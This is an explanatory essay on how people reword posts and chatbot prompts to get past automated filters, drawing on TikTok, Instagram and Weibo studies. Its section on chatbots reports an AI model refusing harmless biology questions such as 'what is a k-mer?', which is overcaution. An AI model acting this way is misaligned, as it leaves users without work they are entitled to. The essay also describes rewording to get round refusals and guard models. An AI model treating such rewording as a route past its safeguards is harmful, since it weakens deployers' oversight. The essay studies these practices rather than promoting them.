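# Benign user evasion and the coevolution of filters with everyday language

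## What is benign evasion, and what kinds of filter does it work around?

Benign evasion is changing one's wording to avoid an automated filter when neither the content nor the purpose breaks a rule the filter is meant to enforce. People do it on social media and in conversations with chatbots. In Illinois Public Media's *From ‘cool’ to ‘selfie’ to ‘slay’*, the linguist Adam Aleksic recounted how members of a mental health community on TikTok wanted to tell their stories and share sources of help. They said "unalive" because users believed that the app suppressed videos in which someone said "kill".

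With a chatbot, the rewording usually follows a refusal. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus, an AI model from Anthropic, refused the question "what is a k-mer?" A k-mer is a run of k letters in a DNA sequence, a term taught in introductory bioinformatics courses. A student who met that refusal might leave out the biology and ask how to list the overlapping four-letter strings in a longer string of letters, which would have much the same harmless answer.

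A filter here is any automated system that blocks, removes, demotes or refuses content. The deployer is the company or body that runs the platform or AI system and its filters.

### What counts as benign

Malicious evasion uses the same devices for content that the rule does forbid. The chat filter on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, masks forbidden words with hash marks. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) documents players who saw a profane or sexual word masked and sent it again in a new spelling. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of new vocabulary in the journal *American Speech*, describes far more serious cases, in which posters add "(in Minecraft)" to a death threat so that it passes for talk about a video game.

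Slang can look just as odd to an outsider without being a response to filters. "Rizz", meaning charisma, emerged in 2022, spread through the streaming site Twitch and was Oxford's word of the year by the end of 2023, according to Aleksic in NPR's *Adam Aleksic discusses 'Algospeak'* (2025). Recommendation algorithms helped it spread faster, but people weren't using it to get a forbidden word past a filter.

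A moderator cannot tell from the word "unalive" alone whether someone is evading a filter benignly, evading it to cause harm, or not evading it at all. "Unalive" is a coded term, meaning a single word, spelling or emoji that stands in for another, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. A TikTok user who writes that a brother "unalived himself" is mourning, and evades the filter benignly. Someone who promises to "unalive" a stranger is disguising a threat. A pupil who writes in a school essay that Hamlet contemplates unaliving himself is not evading a filter, and Aleksic says that middle-school pupils now write such essays. Thirty years after the singer Kurt Cobain died, CNN's Andrew reported in *The death of Nirvana’s frontman is raw for many* that visitors to a Seattle museum had read on a placard that Cobain "un-alived himself at 27". For some speakers the word has become an ordinary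 euphemism, and Aleksic compared it to "passed away" in an interview with The Listener.

Evasion is benign when the message doesn't break the rule that the deployer's filter enforces, whether or not the message is harmful in general. Chinese critics of Xi Jinping have written a phrase that means "narrow-necked bottle" and sounds like his name. Few readers abroad would call that malicious, but it breaks the censor's rule, so it isn't benign evasion. Nor is it benign evasion when a virologist with good intentions rewords a question that an AI company has decided to bar for everyone. A good deal of evasion is therefore neither benign nor malicious, and anyone who counts cases has to decide how to classify it.

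Expecting a filter is enough to make people change their wording, even if no filter exists. Platforms such as TikTok and YouTube publish no list of words to avoid, so users guess. Hughes and colleagues observe that people now also disguise words on sites like Tumblr, which by their account do not monitor text.

### How filters process text

The oldest kind of filter is the word list. It compares a message with a stored set of forbidden strings and masks, deletes or holds back whatever matches. Crude versions match a string wherever it occurs, so a ban on "ass" turns "classical" into "cl***ical". Better versions make exceptions (blocking "butt" but allowing "butter") or remove spaces and punctuation first, to catch words with gaps between their letters. Removing spaces creates new errors, because "as suspected" then contains "ass". Word lists take almost no account of context, so a list that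 includes "kill" matches both "I will kill you" and "this traffic will kill me".

A trained classifier learns from thousands of messages that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. A program splits each message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, converts them into numbers, and adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Each new message x then receives a score s(x), say between 0 and 1, and the filter acts when s(x) reaches a threshold t that the deployer chooses. Neighbouring words affect the score, so a good classifier can distinguish the threat from the complaint about traffic. But it has only the material the deployer supplies, which may be a single caption without the thread, the picture, the writer's history or the intended audience. A spelling that appeared in none of the labelled messages may also break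 into fragments that carry little information about what the writer meant.

AI systems often have a guard model, a separate model that checks their inputs or outputs. Some guard models are classifiers of the sort just described. Others are language models that receive a written policy together with the conversation and output a decision. The deployer can give the guard model the whole exchange, so that it checks an innocent-looking question together with the earlier ones. Checking the output is especially useful against rewording, because the answer to a disguised question may still be in plain words. No guard model can establish from text alone whether a person who claims to be a nurse is one.

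The chatbot itself can also refuse. Developers train it on examples of requests to decline, so the model that would have written the answer writes a refusal instead. It can use the conversation, any attached files and the deployer's instructions, which is often more context than a separate filter receives. But it has no threshold that the deployer can simply adjust, and it may treat two phrasings of the same request differently. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an AI system produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The reworded k-mer question hardly fits that description, because no developer intends to withhold introductory bioinformatics.

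A user often cannot tell a guard model's block from a trained refusal. The researcher at bede.im quotes an on-screen notice that attributes one stoppage to the "safeguards" of Claude Opus 5.5, and adds that Opus discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses freely in the same week it refused the k-mer question. In September 2026 the researcher and a molecular biologist, Joshua Quick, gave several models the same request about a chemical method for clearing human DNA out of patient samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One laboratory's experience is weak evidence about refusals in general, but it shows that an identical request can succeed with one version of a product and fail with the next.

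### False alarms, misses and base rates

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a filter wrongly flags. If 1,000 people write that a joke "killed" them and the filter removes 30 of those posts, the false positive rate for such posts is 3%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that the filter misses. If 100 people make threats with the word "unalive" and 40 of the threats get through, the false negative rate for such threats is 40%. Lowering the threshold t reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

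How much those false alarms matter depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. If two in every thousand comments containing "kill" are real threats, the base rate among those comments is 0.2%. Write b for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. The share of flagged items that really are harmful is then

b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR].

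On a hypothetical platform with a million posts a day, one in a thousand of them harmful, a filter with a 1% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate would catch 900 of the 1,000 harmful posts. It would also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless posts, so about eleven in every twelve flagged posts would be harmless. When harmful posts are rare, even a filter with low error rates gives many harmless users a reason to reword their posts.

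Deployers do respond to such numbers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks on the model by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still barred dual-use work, which can serve medicine or weapons, in fields such as virology and toxicology. The 85% is a change in the number of blocks. Calculating a false positive rate would require knowing how many harmless biology requests arrived and how many of those the filter stopped.

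### Workarounds and the text that filters receive

The linguists Kendra Calhoun and Alexia Fawcett distinguish seven workaround strategies in their research on TikTok, which Hughes and colleagues summarise. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) includes a plain-language list for people without linguistic training. Six broad kinds are enough for a discussion of filters.

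| Kind | What the writer does | Familiar harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Respelling | Swaps, adds or drops characters | "str8" for "straight" |
| Sound-alike | Picks a form that sounds close to the original | "seggs" for "sex" |
| Code word | Uses an ordinary word with an agreed second meaning | "accountant" for "sex worker" |
| Emoji | Puts a picture in place of the word | an ear of corn for "porn" |
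| Paraphrase | Describes the thing without naming it | "the opposite of love" for "hate" |
| Added context | Keeps the content and attaches a reassuring note | "fake body" on a video of someone in swimwear |

Writers combine these methods. They respelled "lesbian" as "le$bian", which became "le dollar bean" because a text-to-speech voice read the dollar sign aloud.

Each technique reflects the user's guess about how the filter works. Respelling defeats a simple word list because the characters no longer match. A code word is harder for the deployer to block with a list, since a ban on "accountant" would also block real accountants who mention their job. Adding context does not help against a word list, so it makes sense only if the user believes the filter also analyzes the rest of the post.

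As people adopt these forms, the text that reaches a filter drifts away from the text its makers built it on. Any such change is called distribution shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right label for each input stays the same. For example, people who used to write "he killed himself" in a message of grief now write "he unalived himself", and the message is as harmless as before. In concept drift, the right label for the same input changes. A snowflake emoji beside a price might once have advertised winter goods, but after dealers adopt the emoji it may advertise cocaine. Covariate shift alters P(x), the distribution of texts, and concept drift alters P(y|x), the probability of a label y given a text x. The old labelled examples are still correct after covariate shift, though they no longer cover what people write, but some of them are wrong after concept drift.

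### From leetspeak to "algospeak"

People disguised words from machines long before TikTok. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols ("1337" for "leet", from "elite"), took shape on the bulletin board systems of the 1980s. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) says its origin is uncertain but treats evasion as its undoubted first use, and favours the hypothesis that hackers wrote this way to keep their material out of keyword searches. Another theory is that users were avoiding text filters that board operators had set up to block talk of hacking. Others describe leetspeak as an in-group joke at the expense of newcomers, and if they are right, the paper is wrong to be so sure that evasion came first. Leetspeak went on to become a common way around the word filters of later forums and games.

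The word "algospeak", a blend of "algorithm" and "speak", appears to date from 2021. It became widely known in April 2022, when Taylor Lorenz wrote in the *Washington Post* about code words and turns of phrase that users adopt to keep moderation systems from removing or down-ranking their posts. Language Log's *Algospeak* (2022) reproduced the passage, and one reader commented there that "a new generation of leetspeak" was being born. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, described the practice as intentionally shortening, misspelling or substituting specific words in social media content.

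Aleksic's book *Algospeak*, published in July 2025, broadened the term "algospeak". In Reuters' *Algospeak* he defined it as "the concept that algorithms are affecting how we speak", with "unalive" as the most surface-level case. He still recognises the older, narrower sense, since he told NPR that "unalive" was "traditional algospeak", and Scientific American's *The Internet Is Making Us Fluent in Algospeak* used that sense to introduce his book. The broad definition suits a history of language, but it also covers "rizz", and so groups words used to evade filters with words that only spread quickly. The narrow sense is more useful for studying filters. It refers to altered or substituted words that social media users adopt so that people understand them and automated moderation does not.

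Even the narrow sense does not require a bad purpose. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) formally defines it as deliberately altering the surface of an expression so that its audience can still recover the meaning but fully automated moderation is less likely to detect it. The mental health videos on TikTok fit this definition. The paper's theoretical model, however, assumes a malicious actor who knows about the filter and distorts language to escape it. That assumption is reasonable for studying toxic speech, but a deployer who applied it to all disguised language would treat the people in those videos as adversaries.

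## Why do people with nothing to hide change their wording?

TikTok creators who disguise harmless words generally say they are protecting their videos from moderation they consider unfair. The most detailed evidence comes from interviews that Klug and colleagues held in June and July 2022. They collected 70 coded terms from news articles and social media posts, then searched TikTok for videos that used them. They skipped videos that used a term literally or showed graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism. They messaged 198 creators and interviewed the 19 who agreed, for about half an hour each. Fifteen lived in the United States, two in Britain and two in Canada. All were between 19 and 32 and had from 14,000 to 554,000 followers. Their videos covered subjects including sex education, LGBTQ+ life, books, pole dancing and comedy.

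Most of them had received at least one notice that a video broke TikTok's rules, such as those on harassment, dangerous acts or nudity. Some had lost videos, and a few had lost their accounts, at least for a time. They drew on these experiences when deciding which words to disguise.

### Four complaints about TikTok's moderation

Most of the creators thought TikTok's moderation ignored context. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, wrote the word "harassment" on screen, and TikTok removed the video as harassment. The creator said similar videos stayed up once the word was partly masked.

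Most also found the moderation random. One called the whole process "luck of the draw". Another had a video restricted under the rules that protect children, although no child appeared in it.

Their third complaint was that TikTok removed harmless videos and left up ones that broke the rules. A sex educator lost a diagram of a vulva while other people's explicit videos stayed up. A pole dancer lost a video filmed in a T-shirt and shorts but kept seeing videos of others in very small bikinis.

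Some creators also believed that the system was biased against marginalized groups. One said that TikTok had buried a video containing the words "gay" and "trans" until the eleventh attempt, and that getting it onto the main feed had taken "a lot of algospeak".

These stories explain why people reword, but they are weak evidence about how TikTok's filters work. The creators themselves judged their removed videos harmless. When a video succeeds on the eleventh upload, the reason may be the new wording, the time of day, or luck.

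Another limitation is that Klug and colleagues found their interviewees by searching for coded terms. They therefore cannot estimate how many creators use these terms or compare them with creators who speak plainly. All 19 interviewees reported fewer problems when they used algospeak, but creators who had tried it and found it useless would probably have stopped using it and never appeared in the search. Sixteen of the 19 were White, so the interviews are weak evidence about racial bias. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is skewed by country, gender, age and ethnicity.

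### How many people do it?

The figure of nearly a third of American social media users having used algospeak comes from TELUS International's *Survey* (2022). TELUS sells content moderation, so it had a commercial interest in showing that the problem was growing. It surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling firm Pollfish on 11 August 2022. Thirty per cent said they had used algospeak, and 51% said they had seen it. Among those aged 18 to 24, 41% said they had used it.

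That 30% does not measure benign evasion. According to a news article from the following month, *From Camping To Cheese Pizza, ‘Algospeak’ Is Taking Over Social Media* (2022), the question was about using emojis or alternative phrases "to circumvent banned terms", including racist and sexual ones. Someone who disguised a slur to insult a stranger would have answered yes. The article also applies the figure to Americans on social media and gaming sites, whereas TELUS applies it to Americans in general.

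No later poll of similar breadth seems to have repeated the question. The best recent figures come from counts of altered words, not surveys. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined 200,913 film-summary videos from 96 Chinese-language YouTube channels, most of which also post on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. The narrators usually say the word aloud and disguise it only in the caption. Zhao extracted the captions and counted the cases where Latin letters replaced Chinese characters for no linguistic reason. About 80% of the channels did this at least once, and about 15% of the videos contained an altered word.

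Both figures are too low for algospeak as a whole, because Zhao did not count emojis, code words or omitted words. They are probably too high for ordinary users, because Zhao chose film summaries for their violence and sex. Even in these summaries, creators usually used plain wording. They disguised words about killing, the most heavily altered group, only 5.5% of the time.

### Guessing at hidden rules

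Researchers use the term "folk theories" for users' own explanations of how a platform works. The best known is about the shadowban, in which a platform reduces the reach of a person's posts without telling them. One pole dancer came to believe that TikTok kept a secret "list of unapproved words" after the sound disappeared from a video in which the dancer had named a sex toy. Others suspected that TikTok scanned speech, and one whispered the risky words.

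A few creators were sceptical. One had talked openly about abortion rights and was surprised that others bothered with coded language. Three suspected that people mistake unpopular videos for suppressed ones. One of the three, who posts about books, called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language" but credited it with keeping many of their own videos online.

People can believe that a platform censors certain topics even if they have never lost a post. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* reports a survey of 627 British users who had posted on the app. Only 12.8% said TikTok had removed something of theirs, and 14.1% said it had suppressed something. But on average, respondents agreed that the algorithm censors swearing, political content, non-erotic sexual content and posts about minority experiences, and did not think the published guidelines forbid any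 of these. Nonbinary respondents were more likely than men to believe that TikTok censors posts about social justice, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they posted such content or reported losing it. People evidently learn what to fear from other users as well as from their own experience.

The researchers had given "very few views" as an example of a sign of suppression, which may have raised the second figure. But users reason the same way without prompting. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative American survey in which a drop in engagement was the most common way users diagnosed their own shadowban, at 44%.

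A user needs very little suspicion to make rewording worthwhile. Let p be the user's estimate of the chance that the plain word triggers a filter, q the same chance for the coded term, L the loss if it happens and c the cost of rewording. Rewording pays whenever

(p − q)L > c.

If a creator would lose $500 from a penalty and thinks that a respelling cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, the expected saving is $5 for a few seconds of typing.

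Experience does little to correct a mistaken belief that a word is suppressed, because a video can flop without being suppressed. Suppose that 30% of a creator's videos flop for ordinary reasons, that a suppressed video always flops, and that the creator initially sees a 10% chance that TikTok suppresses a certain word. After one flop with the word in it, that estimate should rise to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27%. After a second, it should reach 55%. A single success with the plain word would disprove the theory, but a creator who has already switched to a coded term no longer tests it. The creator also credits the coded term when 70% of the new videos do well, as they would have anyway.

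In August 2025, many people posting about protests against immigration raids in the United States called the protests a "music festival". BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) quotes Aleksic, who found no evidence that platforms were suppressing news of the protests. The "festival" videos outperformed plain ones because viewers enjoyed being in on the joke and engaged with them. People took the difference as proof of censorship.

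Deployers could settle many such questions by publishing more about how their filters work. EFF, an American digital rights group, says deployers' usual excuse is that users would cheat if they knew the rules. That is a real concern with malicious users, but secrecy also leads harmless users to work around rules that may not exist.

### Do the feared filters exist?

YouTube told BBC News that it has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok also called the idea a myth. All three companies say they remove or suppress posts only for breaking published guidelines, and that they always notify the user. Aleksic, however, told Reuters that TikTok suppresses the word "kill".

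Users who think certain words count against them and a company that denies having a list of such words could both be partly right. A trained classifier contains no list of words, but "kill" in a caption can still raise the score it gives a video.

The companies' record also gives users some reason to doubt them. BBC News describes leaked documents from 2019 in which TikTok told moderators to suppress videos by users who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok said the policy had been a blunt measure against bullying and was no longer in use. Meta openly reduced the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025. But these policies concerned people and subjects, and they don't show that any company penalizes single words.

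There is some evidence that TikTok filters individual words, mostly outside the ranking of videos. When Klug and colleagues searched TikTok for their 70 coded terms, three, two for suicide and one for cannabis, brought up a reminder of the rules or a helpline number instead of videos. *Censorship by TikTok*, a Wikipedia article, cites a 2022 report in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that TikTok's automatic subtitles replaced terms such as "labor camp" with asterisks. It also mentions reports of a German filter that blocked words related to Nazism, such as "Auschwitz". Blocked searches and starred-out subtitles don't show that using the same word in a video will limit its reach, though users can easily conclude that it will. According to the same article, Citizen Lab, a research group, found no political censorship of TikTok searches in 2021 and could not reach a conclusion about posts.

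Audits of reach have mostly tested political subjects. After an American-led group of investors took over TikTok's US business in early 2026, users accused the platform of burying political posts. Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) reported that new research contradicted the accusation. In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover*, researchers who had tracked public posts by keyword said any censorship must have been too rare to change the overall trends. They could not rule out censorship of words they had not tracked, and they considered the data TikTok releases too limited for finer analysis.

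Ibrahim and Girmay recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour in April 2026. When they treated every hourly count as an independent observation, one side appeared to get less reach in the disputes over Donald Trump and over Israel and Palestine, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But hourly counts of the same video are nearly identical, and when the researchers used one value per account, the gap almost vanished. Cliff's δ, the chance that a random account from one side has the greater reach minus the chance of the reverse, was 0.08 for coverage of Trump and 0.06 for Israel and Palestine, on a scale from −1 to 1.

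Their conclusion that there was no moderate-to-large suppression is slightly too strong for their data. The confidence intervals exclude only δ values above about 0.5, so a δ of 0.4 remains possible. At that value, an account from the favoured side would beat one from the other side in 70% of pairings. The result is evidence against drastic suppression of one political side, but it doesn't show whether TikTok demotes individual posts for their wording.

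None of these audits isolates the effect of a single word. A test that did would need to post many pairs of videos that are identical except that one says "kill" and the other "unalive", assign the versions at random to comparable accounts, and compare their views. Even then, the results might not stay valid for long. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date. TikTok also banned some of the automated accounts used in that study, and in Italy it did so too quickly for the audit to run.

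Platforms do remove content automatically. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), citing TikTok's latest enforcement report, says the company removed about 188.3 million of more than 42.2 billion videos worldwide from April to June 2026, or 0.4%, and that automated systems detected 97.4% of the violations. The automated share was about 87% a year earlier, based on the totals in The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok acted on 93.8% of violating content in the European Union without human review in the second half of 2025.

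TikTok also restored about 6.3 million videos after appeals in that latest quarter, and APP's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* (2026) gives 8.8 million for the quarter before. These numbers are a rough minimum for wrongful removals, since plenty of people never appeal. The 6.3 million is only about one in every 6,700 uploads, but it is also some 69,000 videos a day, and each owner may tell other users what happened. The totals include removals over pictures and sound as well as text, and leave out demotion, so they can't be used to work out how many videos TikTok removed over a word.

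### Money, company and fun

For professional creators, the loss L in the formula is income. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes a creator fund open only to accounts with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views, so a drop in reach could cost creators their pay. It traces the habit of changing wording to YouTube in the mid-2010s, when creators lost advertising revenue for swearing or talking about sex. Klug and colleagues recruited four of their 19 interviewees through coded ways of writing "link in bio", the phrase that sends viewers to a creator's other pages. The comedian Alex Pearlman told BBC News that he rarely says "YouTube" on TikTok because he believes videos mentioning it fail, though TikTok denies penalizing them.

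Zhao found that videos with a built-in advertisement had an alteration rate about 1.3 percentage points lower than other videos, after allowing for caption length and audience size. But creators disguised superlatives such as "most" and "first" more often in sponsored videos, at 3.0% against 2.2% in other videos posted on the same day. Chinese advertising law bans absolute claims, and Douyin warns merchants about them. Creators disguised words about the police less often in sponsored videos, at 1.3% against 3.3%. The pattern is tentative because only 498 videos contained such advertisements, but it suggests that creators with money at stake pay more attention to the written rules and less to the rumoured ones.

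A Douyin vice-president has said that the word restrictions apply only to e-commerce and that the lists in circulation are rumours. Film narrators disguise the words anyway. Zhao concludes that what users believe about moderation matters more than what platforms moderate. The study shows evasion well beyond the published rules, but Zhao could not observe Douyin's filters and so could not tell which of the creators' precautions were unnecessary.

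Some people use coded terms because they enjoy them. Calhoun and Fawcett, quoted in The College Fix's *Academics*, list imitation and language play as motives alongside fear of censorship. Several of the TikTok interviewees said their audiences found the terms funny. The "music festival" videos also offered a sense of belonging, since only insiders understood what was going on.

Others may change their wording to avoid hostile users more than to avoid filters. Some interviewees thought that users reported their videos out of spite. When asked why TikTok removes posts that break no rule, the British respondents rated reports by other users as the most likely reason, at 4.05 on a five-point scale. Disguising a word makes a post harder to find for people who search for that word to attack or report the author. Neither study asked whether people reword posts for this reason, so the motive is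 plausible but poorly documented.

### What it costs the people who do it

The most obvious drawback of changing the wording is that readers may not understand it. After TikTok removed several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Pearlman began to call him "the Island Man", and found that much of his audience didn't know whom he meant. A manager at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which publishes in 32 languages, explains in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that her team's policy is to mask letters with symbols and asterisks but avoid substitute words, because these are often specific to one language, culture or group. Newcomers can still recognize a masked word, although a filter may also match it more easily than a substitute.

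Six of the 19 creators interviewed said that the benefits did not outweigh the frustration of feeling compelled to write this way. A sex educator complained of spending more time dodging TikTok's "little community guidelines bot" than making videos that were "genuine and helpful".

Coded terms can also make serious subjects sound trivial. PBS's *Is Social Media Censorship Unaliving Language* notes how silly they sound in videos about death, politics and race. For a bereaved person, or someone describing an assault, a joke spelling may strike the wrong tone. Some creators avoid the subject instead. Pearlman noticed fewer large accounts talking directly about Epstein after the removals, and thought they were trying to suit the algorithm.

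Zhao points out that when most creators in a genre disguise a word, newcomers assume it is forbidden and disguise it too, so users end up enforcing a restriction that the platform may never have imposed.

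## How do workarounds spread, wear out and enter everyday language?

A coded term usually starts when a deployer blocks a word, or when enough users believe the word is blocked. Users try several replacements, and one or two become common. If the deployer then adds a popular replacement to its filter, users can switch to a new one, return to the plain word, or keep the replacement out of habit. Many terms skip a stage. Some go out of fashion before any filter detects them, and others spread even though no filter ever blocked the original word.

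### How a term catches on

People often borrow a replacement instead of inventing one. Hughes and colleagues point out that many euphemisms for murder and suicide had circulated for more than a decade before strict moderation made them useful. "Mukduk", for murder, comes from a 2007 episode of the American sitcom *The Office*.

The use of "accountant" to mean sex worker began with an actor's joke about his own job. In July 2020 he posted a song on TikTok about telling people he was an accountant, because nobody asks accountants questions. In September the singer Iggy Azalea used the song in a video that drew more than 23.7 million views in three weeks. Performers on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult material, adopted the term to get past filters and avoid awkward conversations offline.

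A large audience makes a coded term easy to understand but also brings it to the deployer's attention. After the US Supreme Court ended federal protection for abortion in June 2022, "camping" became code for helping people travel to another state for an abortion. Within a week, NBC News was explaining the term to its readers. It quoted an academic, Kari Nixon, who said that a code stops being a code if everybody is told what it is.

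The linguist erynn young, writing about TikTok in *@lgosp3@k*, expects much the same to happen to algospeak in general. If deployers build popular coded terms into their filters, using one will attract scrutiny instead of avoiding it. Young therefore thinks flexible ways of altering words serve users better than a fixed vocabulary.

### When the filter catches up

A new coded term is unlikely to trigger a filter, so q is low in the formula (p − q)L > c, where p is the risk with the plain word and q is the risk with the coded term. Once the deployer adds the term to a word list, or retrains a classifier on posts that contain it, q rises towards p and the benefit disappears. If most posts with the coded term break the rules, a classifier may even score it higher than the plain word. In that case q exceeds p, and a harmless user would be safer using the plain word.

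When Klug and colleagues searched TikTok for coded terms in June 2022, three of the terms brought up a helpline or a reminder of the rules. One was "sewer slide", which sounds like "suicide". TikTok had evidently learned what the phrase meant and added it to at least one filter.

A deployer may reasonably want to offer a helpline to someone who searches for suicide and still let other people discuss it. The search doesn't show when TikTok added the phrase or, therefore, how long the filter took to catch up. A search for "unalive", one of the best-known coded terms, still found videos, including one about suicide awareness, so popularity alone had not been enough to get a term blocked.

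### Banned hashtags on Instagram

In 2012, Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, blocking searches for some and attaching warnings to others. For *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) collected about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to compare users' vocabulary before and after the restrictions.

Posts that encourage eating disorders break Instagram's rules, so disguising them is not benign evasion. But not everyone in online eating disorder communities was promoting illness. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes some posts as openly cruel but many others as ambiguous.

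The researchers identified 17 restricted hashtags, then used search patterns and manual checks to find 672 variants of them. Posts with a variant received more engagement than posts without one.

In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) analysed 2.4 million posts from the same collection and compared them with Twitter, which had not restricted the hashtags. They measured each variant's edit distance from the original, which is the fewest characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one word into the other. For example, "anarexia" is one edit from "anorexia", and "anarexyia" is two.

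On Instagram, the share of posts with a variant was 13.1 percentage points higher after the ban than before it. In a sample of 4,043 tweets, the difference was 3.4 points and not statistically significant. Over the whole period, 51.9% of the Instagram posts contained a variant, compared with 15.0% of the tweets. Almost all the variants on Twitter were a single edit from the original. Twitter users discussed the same subject over much the same period, so the comparison is good evidence that the ban, and not just a fashion in spelling, caused much of the change on Instagram.

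The more heavily altered variants spread fastest. In the researchers' statistical models, the odds that a post contained a variant four edits from the original rose by roughly 4% a week, or six- to eightfold over a year. One-edit variants became slightly less common.

Edit distance is a crude measure of disguise, though. The most popular one-edit "variants" included a plural and the adjective "bulimic", which people would have written even without the ban. Most of the popular variants at three and four edits added digits or repeated a letter, so they were further from the original but barely harder to read. The 51.9% figure therefore overstates deliberate disguise. The comparison of posts before and after the ban is more reliable, since people used plurals and adjectives in both periods.

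Newcomers were the most likely to use variants, especially the heavily altered ones. Individual members used fewer variants the longer they stayed, even as the community as a whole used more. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have been proving they belonged or trying to claim a hashtag of their own. Some "newcomers" may have been old members who opened new accounts after Instagram banned them. The data can't distinguish these explanations. If the last is correct, experienced evaders caused part of the change.

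Because Stewart and colleagues reused the original data, and two of them had worked on the first study, their paper extends that study rather than independently replicating it. Later work suggests that the cycle then entered a different stage. According to *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, by 2018 users were leaving out hashtags and other written clues altogether, which left text filters with no new spellings to detect.

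Moderating these communities may still be worthwhile. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok, and found that weaker moderation, as on Twitter/X, allowed echo chambers that amplified pro-anorexia messages. The platforms differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of moderation. But it addresses how harmful the discussion was, whereas a count of spellings shows only how people labelled it.

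### Word choice on Sina Weibo

The Instagram researchers counted changes over weeks and years, while *Tweeting Under Pressure* (Chen, Zhang and Wilson, 2013) tracked them hour by hour on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. The study's software visited the pages of 280,250 users for 44 days in the spring of 2013 and later checked which posts had disappeared. Weibo's error messages showed whether the site had censored a post or its author had deleted it.

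The researchers identified 37 trending topics. Two native Chinese speakers searched the 100 words most closely associated with each topic for new substitutes and found some in 11 topics. In the two most heavily censored topics, substitutes appeared in 63% to 97% of posts and comments, depending on the group of users. Of the 32 topics in which Weibo censored at most 5% of posts, only one, where the substitute was a joke, consistently had more substitutes than original words.

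One of the two heavily censored topics was a story about Xi Jinping and a Beijing taxi driver. At first, the original wording and its substitute were about equally popular. Ten hours after Weibo began to censor posts containing the original, use of the substitute rose sharply and the original became less popular.

This is the clearest record of users reacting to a block, but Chen and colleagues observed such a jump in only one topic and acknowledge that something else may have caused it. The substitute they describe for the man's name in that story was "Beijing taxi driver". People might well write that without thinking of censors, particularly as a story spreads to readers who don't know the name.

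Substitutes also appeared before Weibo censored anything in the two topics, so users must have expected censorship. They used substitutes even more in comments than in posts, although the researchers found that Weibo removed comments only when it deleted the post above them. Under posts that used the original word, 44% of comments still used a substitute in the heavily censored topics, compared with 10% in topics with little censorship.

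Only about 9% of users wrote both the original and a substitute within a topic. The rest used one or the other, and substitutes became more common because later arrivals mostly chose them. The Instagram study likewise found that new arrivals pushed the community towards stranger spellings. In both cases the vocabulary changed mainly through turnover among users, and much less because existing users changed their habits.

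Both sites enforced bans on material that their rules prohibited, so the results may not carry over to people who disguise harmless words because of a rumour. Such users have no block to react to, so they have little reason to replace a term at any particular time. A later study of Weibo, *I know it's sensitive* (Ye and Zhao, 2023), looked more closely at motives. It drew on interviews with 22 users and identified eight ways of recoding words, grouped under two aims, avoiding detection and leaving a message open to more than one interpretation. Some of the recoding was not political. Interviews can explain why people use substitutes, but they can't confirm how quickly substitutes spread after a block.

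### The euphemism treadmill

People were replacing awkward words long before computers filtered text. The psychologist Steven Pinker coined the term "euphemism treadmill" for the way a polite substitute picks up the unpleasant associations of the word it replaced, so speakers need a new one. "Toilet" was once a delicate word connected with dressing and grooming. After people associated it with the fixture, many Americans began to prefer "bathroom" or "restroom".

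Algospeak resembles the euphemism treadmill in that a substitute wears out because it becomes widely used. Once everyone knows what "restroom" or "sewer slide" refers to, the term no longer hides much.

A word on the euphemism treadmill wears out because of how people feel about its subject, but a coded term can stop working just because the filter changes, even if no one has come to dislike it. A new spelling such as "seggs" may get past a word list, but it is no more polite than "sex" to a reader who finds the subject distasteful.

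Publicity also affects euphemisms and coded terms differently. A euphemism is meant to spare people's feelings, so it works best when everyone understands it. A coded term needs an audience that understands it and a filter that doesn't detect it, and the more people explain the term, the more likely the deployer is to find out about it.

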